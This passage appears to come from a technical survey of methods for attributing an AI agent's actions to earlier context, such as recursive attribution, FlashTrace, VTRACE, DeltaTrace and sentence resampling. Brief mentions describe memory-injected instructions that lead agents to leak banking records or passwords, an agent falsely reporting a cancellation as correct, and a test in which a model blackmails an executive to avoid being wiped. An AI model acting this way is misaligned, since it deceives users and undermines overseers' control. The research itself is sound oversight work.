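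This product rule is only one way to combine the maps. It treats the lookup result C5 as an outside source, although the agent's own call produced it. It also assumes that C6's share of C7 carries over to C8 in proportion, which may not be true.

Tokengeist returns a graph without totals. With the same numbers, a link from C8 would need a score of at least 0.85 × 0.62 = 0.527 to survive pruning, so only the link to C7 would remain. At C7 the minimum would be 0.595, which leaves only the link to C6. The trace would be C8 → C7 → C6, provided the program treated the memory as outside text. It would show the memory as the origin and omit the policy, the question and the delay, so it couldn't show that the delay had contributed.

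### How well recursion finds the source

Tang and colleagues tested Tokengeist on MTCABench, their benchmark of 3,970 target passages from 685 conversations in which agents call tools. The conversations come from two collections. In ConFETTI, the longest path from a target to a source averages 3.6 links, and in TauBench it averages 6.9.

Language models produced the first draft of every reference graph. GPT-5.4 chose the targets, favouring IDs, dates, amounts and paraphrased tool results. Four GPT models then each drew graphs for these targets, and a vote among them selected the reference. Three of the paper's authors reviewed 100 of GPT-5.4's graphs and found 95 per cent of them correct or nearly so. One author also decided 52 cases on which the models disagreed or nearly did. Because all four models belong to one family, they may share errors that a vote can't remove.

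The annotators' instructions limit what a good benchmark result can show. An earlier turn counts as a source if it supplies a value or settles a choice between options, but usually not if it only states a general goal. Statements of company policy have no source because the recorded conversations omit the policy. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether facts and values are traced to their sources. It provides little evidence about links like the one from C6 to C7, where a memory supplies a motive.

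Source recall is the percentage of original sources that a trace reaches. With attention averaged over all layers and heads, flat attribution scored 11 to 38 per cent, depending on the model and collection, and Tokengeist scored 82 to 94 per cent. Most of this improvement comes from the recursion. On TauBench, adding only the fixed links between tool results and calls raised average recall from 15.4 to 16.2 per cent, while the full method raised it to 86.9 per cent. The recursive version took about 1.2 seconds per target on TauBench, three to four times as long as flat attribution. With ContextCite as the scorer, it took about 70 seconds.

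Averaged attention is a weak starting point, however, and other flat scorers found up to 58.5 per cent of the sources. The scorer that reached 58.5 per cent only measures how similar two passages are in meaning and uses nothing from inside the model it explains. Applied recursively, it found 80.7 per cent of the sources on ConFETTI, and on TauBench it rose from 39.8 to 76.5 per cent. Because a method that can't measure influence can still find most of the sources, high source recall on this benchmark is weak evidence that a trace shows what caused the agent's output.

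Text similarity was much worse at finding the steps in between. Its F1 for links was 37.4 per cent on ConFETTI and 14.7 on TauBench, against averages of 70.3 and 52.5 for recursive attention. Text similarity would be adequate for an auditor who only needs the original source of an order number, but not for tracing the steps it passed through.

Recall also depends on how far back the source is. The table shows the percentage of sources that averaged attention found on TauBench, first for the flat version and then for the recursive version.

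| Links from target to source | 1–4 turns apart | 5–9 turns apart | 10 or more turns apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.1 → 76.0 | 26.2 → 86.1 | 18.6 → 92.8 |
| 2–3 | 21.0 → 66.7 | 10.5 → 73.0 | 3.7 → 91.2 |
| 4 or more | 3.3 → 6.7 | 6.0 → 87.6 | 0.4 → 95.6 |

Tang and colleagues argue that extra links harm flat attribution more than distance does, citing the fall from 59.1 to 3.3 in the first column. But they also warn that the 3.3 is based on only 15 sources, too few to interpret. The fall to 21.0 one row higher is better evidence, and it is about as large as the fall to 18.6 along the top row. ConFETTI shows the same pattern, with falls from 65.0 to 29.9 and to 31.8. Distance therefore seems to harm flat attribution about as much as extra links do, and recursion helps with both by replacing one long search with several short ones.

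Oddly, recursive recall is highest for the most distant sources. Many lookups in these conversations depend on an ID that the customer gives at the start, so many traces may end at the same few opening messages.

A trace can also lead to the origin of a mistake. In one conversation, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then said to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancelled the flight anyway and reported success. The reference graph for that report leads back to the original request but leaves out the correction. For unsupported or wrong statements like this, recursion with averaged attention raised the F1 for finding the misleading source from 0.16 to 0.66. The score for finding the evidence that the agent should have used stayed below 0.3, so a trace is a poor way to find what an agent overlooked.

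Most of these tests used small open models to score text they hadn't written, such as GPT-4.1's TauBench conversations. Tang and colleagues also had two of the models regenerate the agent's turns and then score their own text. Recursive attribution still beat flat attribution every time. With Llama-3.1-8B on ConFETTI, the F1 for links was 83.0 per cent with recursive attribution and 52.5 per cent with flat attribution. This check included only targets for which the model had reproduced the whole path, which favoured short paths.

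### Tracing through long reasoning

Tokengeist moves from turn to turn, but a thought such as C7 can run to thousands of tokens and restate earlier conclusions. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) handles this by scoring every generated token against all the tokens before it, then averaging the scores for each pair of sentences. Its graphs connect pieces of text, unlike the attribution graphs that describe a model's internal features.

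*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that scoring every output token separately is slow, because the work grows with the square of the length of the passage to be explained. Their method, FlashTrace, scores a whole passage in a single pass. Some of the credit goes to reasoning tokens, and FlashTrace passes that share back towards the original input, one hop at a time. Pan and colleagues report that this was more than 130 times faster than earlier methods on material such as long documents, mathematics and code. Even a single hop back made the scores more faithful.

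FlashTrace follows a limited number of hops. VTRACE, which Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, developed for models that read both images and text, adds up all possible paths. Let *W* be a table of direct scores between every pair of tokens, scaled so that the largest is 1. The combined scores are

*R* = γ*W* + γ²*W*² + γ³*W*³ + … = (*I* − γ*W*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Each entry of *W*² adds up the products along all paths with two links, *W*³ does the same for three links, and so on. The constant γ sets how much longer paths count. Without the scaling and with γ = 1, this formula gives the totals in the refund table. With γ = 0.5, C6 would receive 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.434 = 0.21 and C7 would receive 0.31, so the thought would again rank above the memory. The choice of γ can therefore change which component an investigator looks at first.

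In one of their examples, a police officer's cap was important evidence for the model's answer. Direct scores ranked the relevant part of the image 164th out of 176. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to second. The evidence had reached the answer over many weak links, through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Tokengeist's pruning would discard such links if a much stronger one led from the same turn.

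To compare methods, Yuan and colleagues removed the highest-ranked tokens first and measured how quickly the original response became less likely. VTRACE did best on all six of their benchmarks. The other methods included FlashTrace and FlowTracer. FlowTracer, from *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026), treats attention weights as the capacities of a network and traces the flow towards the answer. When Yuan and colleagues left out the indirect paths, VTRACE's average score on the removal test rose from 0.187 to 0.273 (lower is better).

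DeltaTrace takes a different approach. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DELTATRACE*, keep the entire response fixed, usually reasoning and answer together, and run the model over it twice. One run has the original context, and in the other a neutral marker replaces the context tokens under study. If *F* is the log-probability of the response, the method divides the difference among those tokens:

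Δ*F* = *F*(original) − *F*(masked) = *A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*ₙ

Ordinary gradients can't divide the difference exactly, because they describe tiny changes. Suppose an operation squares its input, which is 1 in the masked run and 3 in the original. The output rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, which predicts a change of 6 × 2 = 12. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two points, (9 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 4, which gives 4 × 2 = 8. When an operation multiplies two values that both change, the method splits their joint effect equally between them. It works backward through the whole model in this way, so the token scores add up to the measured difference.

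This needs no hops through the reasoning, because the reasoning is part of the target. In the refund run, an investigator could explain C7 and C8 together:

log p(C7, C8 | C1, …, C6) = log p(C7 | C1, …, C6) + log p(C8 | C1, …, C7)

The first term captures the memory's effect on the thought, which a map of C8 alone would miss. However, everything in C7 counts equally, whether or not it relates to the refund. If most of C7 were an apology for the delay, the lookup result could score higher than the memory.

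| Method | What it passes back | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace | Credit for a whole passage, one hop at a time | One pass per passage |
| VTRACE | Positive scores along all paths | A median of 0.26 seconds for a full response, and 31 GB of memory at about 3,000 tokens |
| DeltaTrace | Positive and negative shares of a change in log-probability | Two forward runs and one backward pass, with about the same total time as one-hop FlashTrace on 16 examples |

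Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with six other methods on 1,243 retrieval and reasoning examples for the model Qwen3-8B. In a similar removal test, DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks. FlashTrace did better on the other three, which ask for several facts at once, but DeltaTrace found more of the annotated evidence on them. The better method for those three tasks therefore depends on whether the test measures the model's response or agreement with annotations.

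These results may not carry over to agents. Yuan and colleagues say they have not yet tested longer agent interactions, and in those runs tool results repeatedly interrupt the model's text. The table *W* also has an entry for every pair of tokens, so a run of 12,000 tokens needs 16 times as many entries as one of 3,000.

### Why negative scores matter

Some text makes an action less likely. VTRACE sets negative contributions to zero, and attention weights can't be negative, so a map made with either may hide this effect or show it as support. Over several hops, this can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the agent in the refund run had also written that the policy might not cover a delay of two days, that this thought lowered the log-probability of the refund by 1.0, and that the policy accounted for 80 per cent of the thought. Multiplying the two gives the policy a contribution of −0.8 along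 this path. Without signs it would be +0.8, and the company might conclude that its policy had encouraged the refund.

Text with a negative score may still have been useful. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) notes that tokens with negative scores may belong to a mistaken but necessary exploration that eventually leads the model to the right solution. An investigator who deleted them from the map would lose the reasoning in which the model considered and rejected an alternative.

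### Causes further back in a run

Chen and colleagues' benchmark is closer to the question about the memory, because many of the causes it labels are instructions or other influences on the agent's decisions. It contains 1,351 runs from tests of agent security, covering completed tasks, unsafe actions and refusals. Each run has one labelled root cause. In one run, an instruction stored in the agent's memory led it to disclose banking records after other tool calls. A language model drafted the labels and a model-based reviewer checked them, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some runs have other plausible explanations.

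They tested leave-one-out and the temporal gain of Qian and colleagues, which they call incremental attribution. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method ranked the labelled cause first.

| Action to explain | Leave-one-out, cause directly before the action | Leave-one-out, cause further back | Temporal gain, cause directly before the action | Temporal gain, cause further back |
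|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed task | 100 | 12.0 | 100 | 46.9 |
| Unsafe action | 85.2 | 36.8 | 41.3 | 30.1 |
| Refusal | 94.6 | 44.6 | 18.0 | 12.7 |

The two perfect scores mean little, because in those runs only the system instructions and the user's request usually came before the action. The decline of leave-one-out is consistent with provenance collapse. Temporal gain, which leaves later steps out of the comparison, should be less affected, and for completed tasks it was. But leave-one-out still scored higher than temporal gain on distant causes of unsafe actions and refusals, so restatement can't explain all the errors.

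For some unsafe actions, the labels also list an attack chain, through which an attacker's influence spread, and an execution chain, through which the agent carried out the action. Depending on the source of the runs, the three components ranked highest by leave-one-out contained 64 to 90 per cent of the execution chain but only 21 to 29 per cent of the attack chain. A flat map may therefore show how an agent leaked a password but omit the conversation that persuaded it to. Chen and colleagues did not test a recursive method, so it is still unknown whether recursion would recover these earlier influences as well as it recovers IDs and dates.

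### How errors compound over hops

Recursion can only continue from turns that the scorer has found, so if the right turn is missing from the candidates at one hop, everything behind it may be lost. Suppose a scorer finds the right turn 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. It would then recover a complete seven-hop path only 48 per cent of the time. Tokengeist should do better than this simple calculation suggests, because the links from tool results to their calls need no scoring and a source is often reachable by more than one route.

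These advantages don't make up for a poor scorer. AttnTrace computes attention over random samples of the context. With Phi-4-mini, the smallest of the four models, it had a flat F1 of 8.7 per cent for links on TauBench, and recursion raised this to only 9.2 per cent. With averaged attention, recursion raised the same model's F1 from 18.7 to 52.3 per cent.

Under the product rule, mistakes close to the action do the most damage because every later share depends on them. If the map for C7 should have given the memory 0.40 and the policy 0.35, the memory's total would fall from 0.634 to 0.448 but still rank first. If instead the map for C8 should have given C7 only 0.20 and the policy 0.45, the policy's total would be 0.46 and the memory's 0.34, so the investigator would have blamed the wrong source.

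Even accurate maps can combine into a false path. After the first hop, Tokengeist explains the whole text of a turn, including parts that the next step never used. C7 might contain one sentence based on the memory and another that proposes a refund because of the delay. If the refund call relied only on the second sentence, both links in C8 → C7 → C6 would be correct, yet the memory would not have influenced the call through C7. Tang and colleagues suggest tracing single sentences as an extension, but they point out that the model wrote each turn in one continuous pass, so it isn't clear what explaining a fragment would mean.

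## Drawing the map and comparing one step with the next

Once an investigator has a map for each step of the refund run and has traced the credit for the call C8 back to outside sources, they still have to find where the agent's basis for acting changed. What they find depends partly on how they draw the maps, because the same scores can look like a sudden change in one picture and no change in another.

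### Text, grids, bars and graphs

Highlighted text is the easiest display to read. Qian and colleagues print a run as a series of components, mark the highest-scoring ones with a red border and a medal, and shade the top sentences inside them. In one of their runs, an agent that safeguards deliveries heard about a rainstorm from the user, updated its memory, and sent the parcel to the garage instead of the front door. The shading fell on two memory entries, a high risk level and heavy rain. A reader can see at once that these entries justified the change, because the instructions required the agent to update its decision when the risk rose. So an action can be correct even when it rests mostly on memory. But a highlighted page shows the attribution for only one target, so a reader who wants to compare two steps has to switch between two copies of the run.

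A grid shows the scores for all the steps, with a row for each generated step and a column for each source. For the refund run, it has four rows and seven columns, and 18 of the 28 cells hold scores, because a step can't draw on anything that came later. Captum draws the same kind of grid for single tokens. The user can also define the columns. This helps because the model's software splits "Palm" into two pieces that mean nothing separately. "Palm Coast" can be one column, or share a column with "FL" so that the program replaces city and state together.

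Inseq draws its heatmaps in a notebook, in a browser or on the command line. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Interpretability for sequence generation models*, a copy of the library's documentation, Inseq can also merge token scores into larger units and show the model's probability and entropy at each generated token. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, so unlike attribution scores, it shows where the model was uncertain.

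In a long run, the grid has too many columns to read. An investigator can instead add up the scores for each type of source, divide each sum by the row's total and draw one stacked bar per step. A shift from the user's question to the memory appears as one colour replacing another. The bars don't show shifts between sources of the same type. If the agent had looked up two orders and begun to rely on the wrong one, the band for tool results would stay the same.

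A dependency graph is better for tracing a path through several steps. Tang and colleagues draw arrows from the insurance claim in their airline conversation back to the customer's messages and print the raw score on each arrow. They warn that attention scores are small, typically between 0.01 and 0.15, and have no common scale across the graph. An arrow scored 0.10 near the end of a run therefore isn't necessarily a stronger link than one scored 0.05 near the beginning.

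### Curves and landscapes

A curve of ψ, the log-probability from the temporal-gain method, after each component of the run can show how the final action became likely. In the refund example, this curve rises most steeply at the memory, C6. The probability itself is 0.00002 after C5, 0.0045 after C6 and 0.30 after C7, so a curve of these values looks flat until the thought, C7, which then seems to be the turning point. Both curves are accurate, because the memory multiplied the probability by about 245 and the thought by only 67, but the thought added far more in absolute terms.

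The steepest rise is often not at the main cause. Chen and colleagues scored 1,349 runs by temporal gain, and the labelled cause ranked first in only 36.9 per cent of them. But the mean reciprocal rank was 0.616, which implies that the labelled cause was typically second or third when it wasn't first. An investigator should therefore look at several of the largest rises. The curve also describes only one fixed wording of the action, unlike the outcome curves that come from resampling.

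Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, track several possible answers at once. Their method works on multiple-choice questions. After each thought, it takes the question and the reasoning so far as a state *s* and computes the distance to each answer *c*, where |*c*| is the number of tokens in the answer:

d(*s*, *c*) = p(*c* | *s*)^(−1/|*c*|)

The distance is 1 if the model is certain of the answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. The exponent keeps long answers from looking distant just because of their length. The method then divides each distance by the sum of them all. Suppose someone treated a refund, a status report and a voucher as the possible answers in the refund run, and their distances after C6 were 2, 3 and 5. The state would be the list (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), with the refund closest.

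Zhou and colleagues put the correct answer first in every list so that they can combine many questions in one picture. The t-SNE algorithm then places the states on a plane so that similar lists lie close together. Darker areas contain more states, and separate panels show successive fifths of the reasoning. In one comparison, reasoning that ended in a wrong answer had often settled near that answer after 20 to 40 per cent of the thoughts, while correct reasoning settled in the last fifth.

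Distances on a t-SNE plane are hard to interpret because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than lengths. Zhou and colleagues say that their main claims rest on the original lists. This is true of their finding that wrong answers settle early, where the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008). But they also correlate accuracy with how directly the reasoning moves towards its end, which they compute from positions on the plane.

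Their measure of uncertainty, the entropy of the list of distances, has a different problem. They interpret low entropy as a strong preference for one answer. With distances of 2, 100 and 100, the model clearly prefers one answer, and the entropy is 0.74. With distances of 2, 2 and 100, the model favors two answers equally, yet the entropy is only 0.19. The measure falls when the model rules out one answer and leaves the rest close together. Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise in uncertainty during reasoning to exploration, but this calculation makes that explanation doubtful.

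A landscape shows which answer the model favoured at each point but not which text led it to favour that answer. It also needs a fixed list of answers. Zhou and colleagues note that when a language model generates the incorrect options for an open-ended task, they may be so implausible that the landscape reveals little. An agent with dozens of possible next actions would present the same difficulty.

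### How far the basis moved

Shares by source type make it possible to measure how much the basis changed. Let *p* and *q* be the shares for two steps. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σₖ |*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|

The distance between two steps is the amount of credit that would have to move to turn one bar into the other. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the steps have no source type in common. The table uses invented shares for the refund run, with credit traced back to outside sources.

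| Step | Policy | User | Tool result | Memory | Distance from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3, thought: look up the order | 0.30 | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| C4, order lookup | 0.29 | 0.71 | – | – | 0.01 |
| C7, thought in favour of a refund | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| C8, refund | 0.061 | 0.132 | 0.173 | 0.634 | 0.066 |

The distance between the two thoughts, C3 and C7, is ½ (0.25 + 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.70) = 0.85. The distance between C7 and the refund call is only 0.066. The shift therefore happened between the two thoughts, and the refund call only acted on it.

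This result depends on tracing. In the flat map for C8, the thought C7 receives 0.62 of the credit. If the investigator treats the agent's own text as another source type, the distance from C7 to C8 is 0.62 instead of 0.066. The bars would show a second large shift at the refund, although the agent was only acting on what it had just written.

Part of the 0.85 comes from the growth of the context. The lookup result and the memory did not exist when the agent wrote C3, so any credit they receive at C7 counts as change. Even a scoring method that ignored the run and gave every earlier component an equal share would produce a distance of 0.33 between C3 and C7 after tracing, though this is well below the measured distance. The investigator can also compare only the sources that both steps could use. The policy and the user's question split their remaining credit 0.33 to 0.67 at C7, compared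 with 0.30 to 0.70 at C3, a distance of just 0.03. The agent had hardly changed the balance between the two, but new material had taken credit from both.

Small distances need a different check. Methods such as ContextCite delete parts of the context at random, so two runs on the same step produce slightly different maps. Because the formula adds absolute differences, these errors don't cancel out and tend to make small distances larger. Before interpreting the 0.066, an investigator should score C8 several times and measure the distances between the resulting maps.

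### Drawing choices that create or hide a shift

Suppose the scores are drops in log-probability and the context contributes 0.25 for every token the agent wrote. If C3, C4, C7 and C8 have 8, 12, 80 and 20 tokens, their rows add up to 2, 3, 20 and 5. The next table shows each score scaled in two ways. The first number in each cell is the score divided by its row's total, and the second is the score divided by 14, the largest score in the run.

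| Step | Policy | User | Tool result | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.70 / 0.10 | – | – |
| C4 | 0.29 / 0.06 | 0.71 / 0.15 | – | – |
| C7 | 0.05 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 1.00 |
| C8 | 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.17 / 0.06 | 0.63 / 0.23 |

When normalised by step, the grid shows the user's question losing most of its influence at C7 and the memory keeping its influence at C8. When the grid is normalised over the run, the question looks about as influential at C7 as at C4, and the memory seems to fade before the refund, but only because of C7's length. Chen and colleagues sum the log-probabilities of the target's tokens for their curve and average them for leave-one-out. Summing and averaging rank the sources for a single target identically, but the choice matters when comparing targets of different lengths.

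Normalising by step can make noise look like strong reliance on the user. C4's row would add up to 1 even if removing any part of the context barely changed C4. Printing the average score per token beside each row would let readers see which rows to ignore.

The length of a source matters whenever a method scores single tokens. Suppose the policy has 500 tokens, the user's question 10, the lookup result 30 and the memory 140, and the shares above are sums of token scores. If the investigator averages the token scores instead, the user's question has the largest share at C7 (0.50), and the memory's share falls to 0.25. The distance between C3 and C7 drops from 0.85 to 0.50. Tokengeist's rule of giving a turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence also favours long turns, because they have more sentences that could score highly by chance.

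Absolute values can hide a reversal. If the policy's score changed from +0.30 to −0.30 and nothing else changed, a map of absolute values would show no shift. Captum gives an example in which a model labels a film review as positive after reading four labeled sample reviews. All four samples made the correct label less likely, including the positive one.

However, dividing signed scores by their total doesn't always give usable shares. Scores of 3, 2 and −4 add up to 1, so the first source would get a share of 300 per cent. The investigator can divide by the sum of the absolute values instead. The distance formula then still gives a result between 0 and 1, and the policy's reversal counts as 0.30.

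A cut-off can make a partial change look complete or hide a small one. If a display keeps only sources that score at least 85 per cent of the row's highest score, C3 and C4 show only the user, and C7 and C8 show only the memory. The distance of 0.85 then becomes 1, and the distance of 0.066 becomes 0. The distortion is worse when two sources are nearly tied. If they score 0.55 and 0.45 in one step and 0.45 and 0.55 in the next, the distance is 0.10, but the display shows one completely replacing the other.

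A fixed cut-off can also determine whether a link appears. In an example on the Ecosyste.ms page, Inseq links the word "hospital" in a generated sentence to the word "sick" in an earlier one. "Sick" scores 0.516 and the cut-off is 0.460, so a slightly higher cut-off would have removed the link.

The colour scale raises similar problems. Attention sinks can score so high that everything else turns pale. Software may also stretch the colours from the lowest score to the highest. In the heatmap for Dave's hobbies, where almost all scores are positive, this would give the weakest supporting words the colour readers associate with opposition. A fixed scale with a neutral colour at zero avoids this and makes separate maps comparable.

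### Data flow and labels written by a model

Many tools for viewing runs don't measure influence. A plain log shows only the order of events. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the flow of data from such logs. Its prototype draws each tool call as one kind of node and each input or output, such as a file or a returned value, as another. It links an output to a later call if the call's arguments contain an identifier, filename or web address from that output. Shared words, values or table columns count only as possible links. A language model can then propose changes to the graph, which the program accepts only if they respect the order of events and the graph's format. The graph keeps these three kinds of evidence distinct, so an auditor can tell an exact match from a model's suggestion.

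In a physics task, the graph showed that an agent had used one calculated constant in two energy calculations and then in the final frequency, which was hard to see in the log. AgentTrails can also merge similar calls from several runs into one graph, where links found in more runs are drawn thicker. For an analysis of cancer data, Wu and colleagues merged the three highest-scoring runs and found that the lower-scoring ones contained extra calls off the main path. The accuracy of the links is still uncertain. Wu and colleagues have annotated 234 links in ten runs by hand but have not yet reported a full evaluation.

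In the refund run, this method would link the order number in C8 to the lookup result C5 by an exact match. This is useful because the attribution system tested on A³Bench was poor at finding where values came from. But the memory C6 shares no identifier with the refund call, so at best the method would find a possible link through the word "refund". The thought C7 would not appear, since the graph contains only tool calls and their data. An investigator who relied on this graph would know where the order number came from but not why the agent issued a refund.

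Other viewers have a language model read the run. *Welcome to Docent* introduces one such tool, which the research laboratory Transluce built for summarising, grouping and searching transcripts. Transluce points out that one transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, too many for a person to read routinely. In a typical analysis, a model checks each transcript for a particular behaviour, such as trying to open files that don't exist, and a later step groups the cases by root cause. Transluce also suggests comparing failed and successful runs of the same task and checking whether the failures found explain the gap in scores.

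The "root cause" in such a report is the reading model's interpretation of the text, which depends on the prompt. Transluce's sample prompts include one for a short summary of "any mistakes the agent made". In the refund run no step failed and the customer was pleased, so a model with this prompt might report nothing. If the model were told to list the reason the agent gave for each action, it would probably notice the argument for a refund in C7, but it could still miss the memory if C7 didn't mention it.

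The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meridian Labs built a similar tool, Inspect Scout, which can process thousands of transcripts in parallel. It uses programs called scanners to label events such as refusals, calls to unavailable tools and signs that a model knows it is being evaluated. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends checking a sample of each scanner's labels against known correct answers, with several human annotators where the judgement is subjective. For a label such as "the agent changes its reason", this check can establish that people read the step in the same way, but not that the new reason affected the action. Labels are therefore most useful for choosing which steps of a long run to map, since scoring every step by repeated deletion would be slow.

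## Finding the sentences that decide a stretch of reasoning

A thought such as C7 can run to dozens of sentences, and the sentence with the highest attribution score for the refund call may have decided nothing. In an experiment in *Thought Branches*, a model read résumés and reasoned about whether to interview the candidate. When its reasoning included "Therefore, the answer is no", the final answer was no 99 per cent of the time. But writing that sentence hardly changed the outcome, because the earlier reasoning had already settled it. An attribution map treats the written text as fixed, so it would probably give the sentence a high score anyway.

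Suppose C7 has four sentences, and an investigator lets the model continue 100 times from just before each sentence and 100 times from just after it. The refund rates below are invented.

| Sentence in C7 | Refunds before it (%) | Refunds after it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "The parcel is two days late." | 58 | 60 |
| "Past refunds earned high ratings." | 60 | 80 |
| "A refund would suit this customer." | 80 | 97 |
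| "I will issue the refund." | 97 | 100 |

The sentence about ratings changed the outcome more than the last sentence, which states the call. The last sentence could easily get the highest attribution score, even though the model was almost certain to issue a refund before that sentence.

### Resampling from each sentence

Bogdan and colleagues used this kind of resampling on their mathematical reasoning texts, which averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Their procedure has five steps:

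1. Split the reasoning into sentences, *S*₁ to *S*_M.
2. For a sentence *S*ᵢ, keep everything before it and let the model write on to a final answer 100 times. Each of these continuations, or rollouts, begins with a replacement sentence *T*ᵢ.
3. Collect another 100 rollouts that keep *S*ᵢ and start just after it.
4. From the rollouts in step 2, discard those in which *T*ᵢ means roughly the same as *S*ᵢ.
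5. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The rollouts that keep one sentence also serve as the rollouts that replace the next, so each position needs only one batch of 100. Let *A* be the final answer when the sentence stays and *A*′ the answer when the model replaces it. The counterfactual importance of the sentence is

importance(*S*ᵢ) = D_KL[ p(*A*′ | *T*ᵢ differs from *S*ᵢ) ‖ p(*A*) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

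D_KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₓ *p*(*x*) ln[ *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) ]

Suppose the main answer makes up 80 per cent of answers with the sentence and 30 per cent without it, and all other answers count as one alternative. In the order that Bogdan and colleagues use, the importance is 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.58 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With the two distributions swapped, it is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7) = 0.53 nats, so comparing results from different sources requires knowing the order. The divergence is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the sentence made the main answer more or less likely. When there are only two outcomes, such as refund or no refund, the plain difference of 50 percentage points is easier to interpret.

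Step 4 can change the result a great deal. In the refund example, suppose 60 of the 100 replacements for "Past refunds earned high ratings" also mention the ratings, and 80 per cent of the rollouts from these replacements end in a refund. The other 40 mention something else, and 30 per cent of their rollouts end in a refund. Together they give the rate of 60 per cent in the table. The sentence has an importance of 0.10 nats without the filter and 0.58 with it.

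The unfiltered comparison is also legitimate. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) defines a step's importance as its advantage, meaning how far it moves the model from what one would have expected before the step. For the sentence about ratings, the advantage is 80 − 60 = 20 points. This measures how much the outcome depended on that particular sentence happening to be sampled, while the filtered difference of 50 points measures how much it depended on mentioning the ratings at all. The same paper describes a strong model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer when resampled from any step. Every step then has an advantage of zero, although the model may need the intermediate results.

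To judge whether two sentences mean the same, Bogdan and colleagues use a small embedding model to convert each into a vector, or list of numbers, and measure the vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. They count sentences as different if the similarity is below 0.8, the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in their data. A different embedding model would give a different median, so 0.8 isn't a general standard. Similarity may also be high for sentences with opposite meanings, such as "the policy allows a refund" and "the policy does not allow a refund". An investigator should read some pairs on either side of the threshold before relying on it.

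### What a forced answer misses

Forcing an immediate answer after each sentence can miss a turning point, as in one problem that Bogdan and colleagues studied. The problem asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the first digit begins with a zero in binary.

From sentence 6 to sentence 12, fewer and fewer rollouts ended in the correct answer. Sentence 13 introduced the idea of converting the number to decimal first, and the share of correct rollouts rose sharply. Forced answers at the same point were never correct, since the model had not yet done the conversion.

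Bogdan and colleagues list five replacements for sentence 13. The two that led to the correct answer both set out to convert the whole number. Of the three that failed, two began converting individual digits and one only proposed to think about the conversion. Five rollouts are too few to prove it, but they suggest that the decision to convert the whole number mattered more than its exact wording.

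### Which sentences matter most

GPT-4o labelled each sentence by its function in the reasoning. Calculations made up about a third of the sentences, recalled facts a fifth, plans 15.5 per cent and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking, 14 per cent. The analysis left out everything after the point where more than 98 per cent of rollouts gave the same answer. Plans and expressions of uncertainty had higher average importance than calculations and recalled facts.

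Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the resampling with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, again with ten correct and ten incorrect solutions, so the result is less likely to be specific to one model. But they used the same ten problems, so the replication doesn't show whether the pattern holds for other tasks.

*Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) reports how far the probability of the answer fell when each of 13,737 spans of reasoning was masked. Calculation chains were 11 times overrepresented among the critical spans. This doesn't contradict the resampling result, because masking a calculation leaves the rest of the text in place and gives the model no chance to redo the calculation. Masking therefore tests what the written answer depends on, much as leave-one-out does.

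The results in *Thought Branches* are a more direct challenge, because some members of the same group used the same importance measure. They studied a test in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 reasoning texts that led to blackmail and resampled every sentence 100 times. Average importance was fairly uniform across sentence types, and plans did not stand out. Plans were more important than other sentences in the mathematics problems, but that may not hold for decisions like the refund.

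Sometimes no single sentence decides the outcome. In another experiment in *Thought Branches*, a model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint favouring a wrong answer. For 40 questions on which the hint worked, the researchers chose reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They added the first sentence of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint, then the first two, and so on, and let the model finish 100 times from each point. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they added sentences. The memory of well-rated refunds could influence C7 in the same way, by making many sentences slightly more favourable to a refund. A search for one large jump would then find nothing, even though the memory had changed the outcome.

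### Receiver heads and suppressed attention

Bogdan and colleagues also used the model's attention to find important sentences. For each attention head, they averaged the attention between every pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, leaving out those fewer than four sentences away. Most heads spread their attention widely, but some concentrated it on a few sentences. They called these receiver heads and identified them by their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. A sentence's score is the average attention it receives from the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis.

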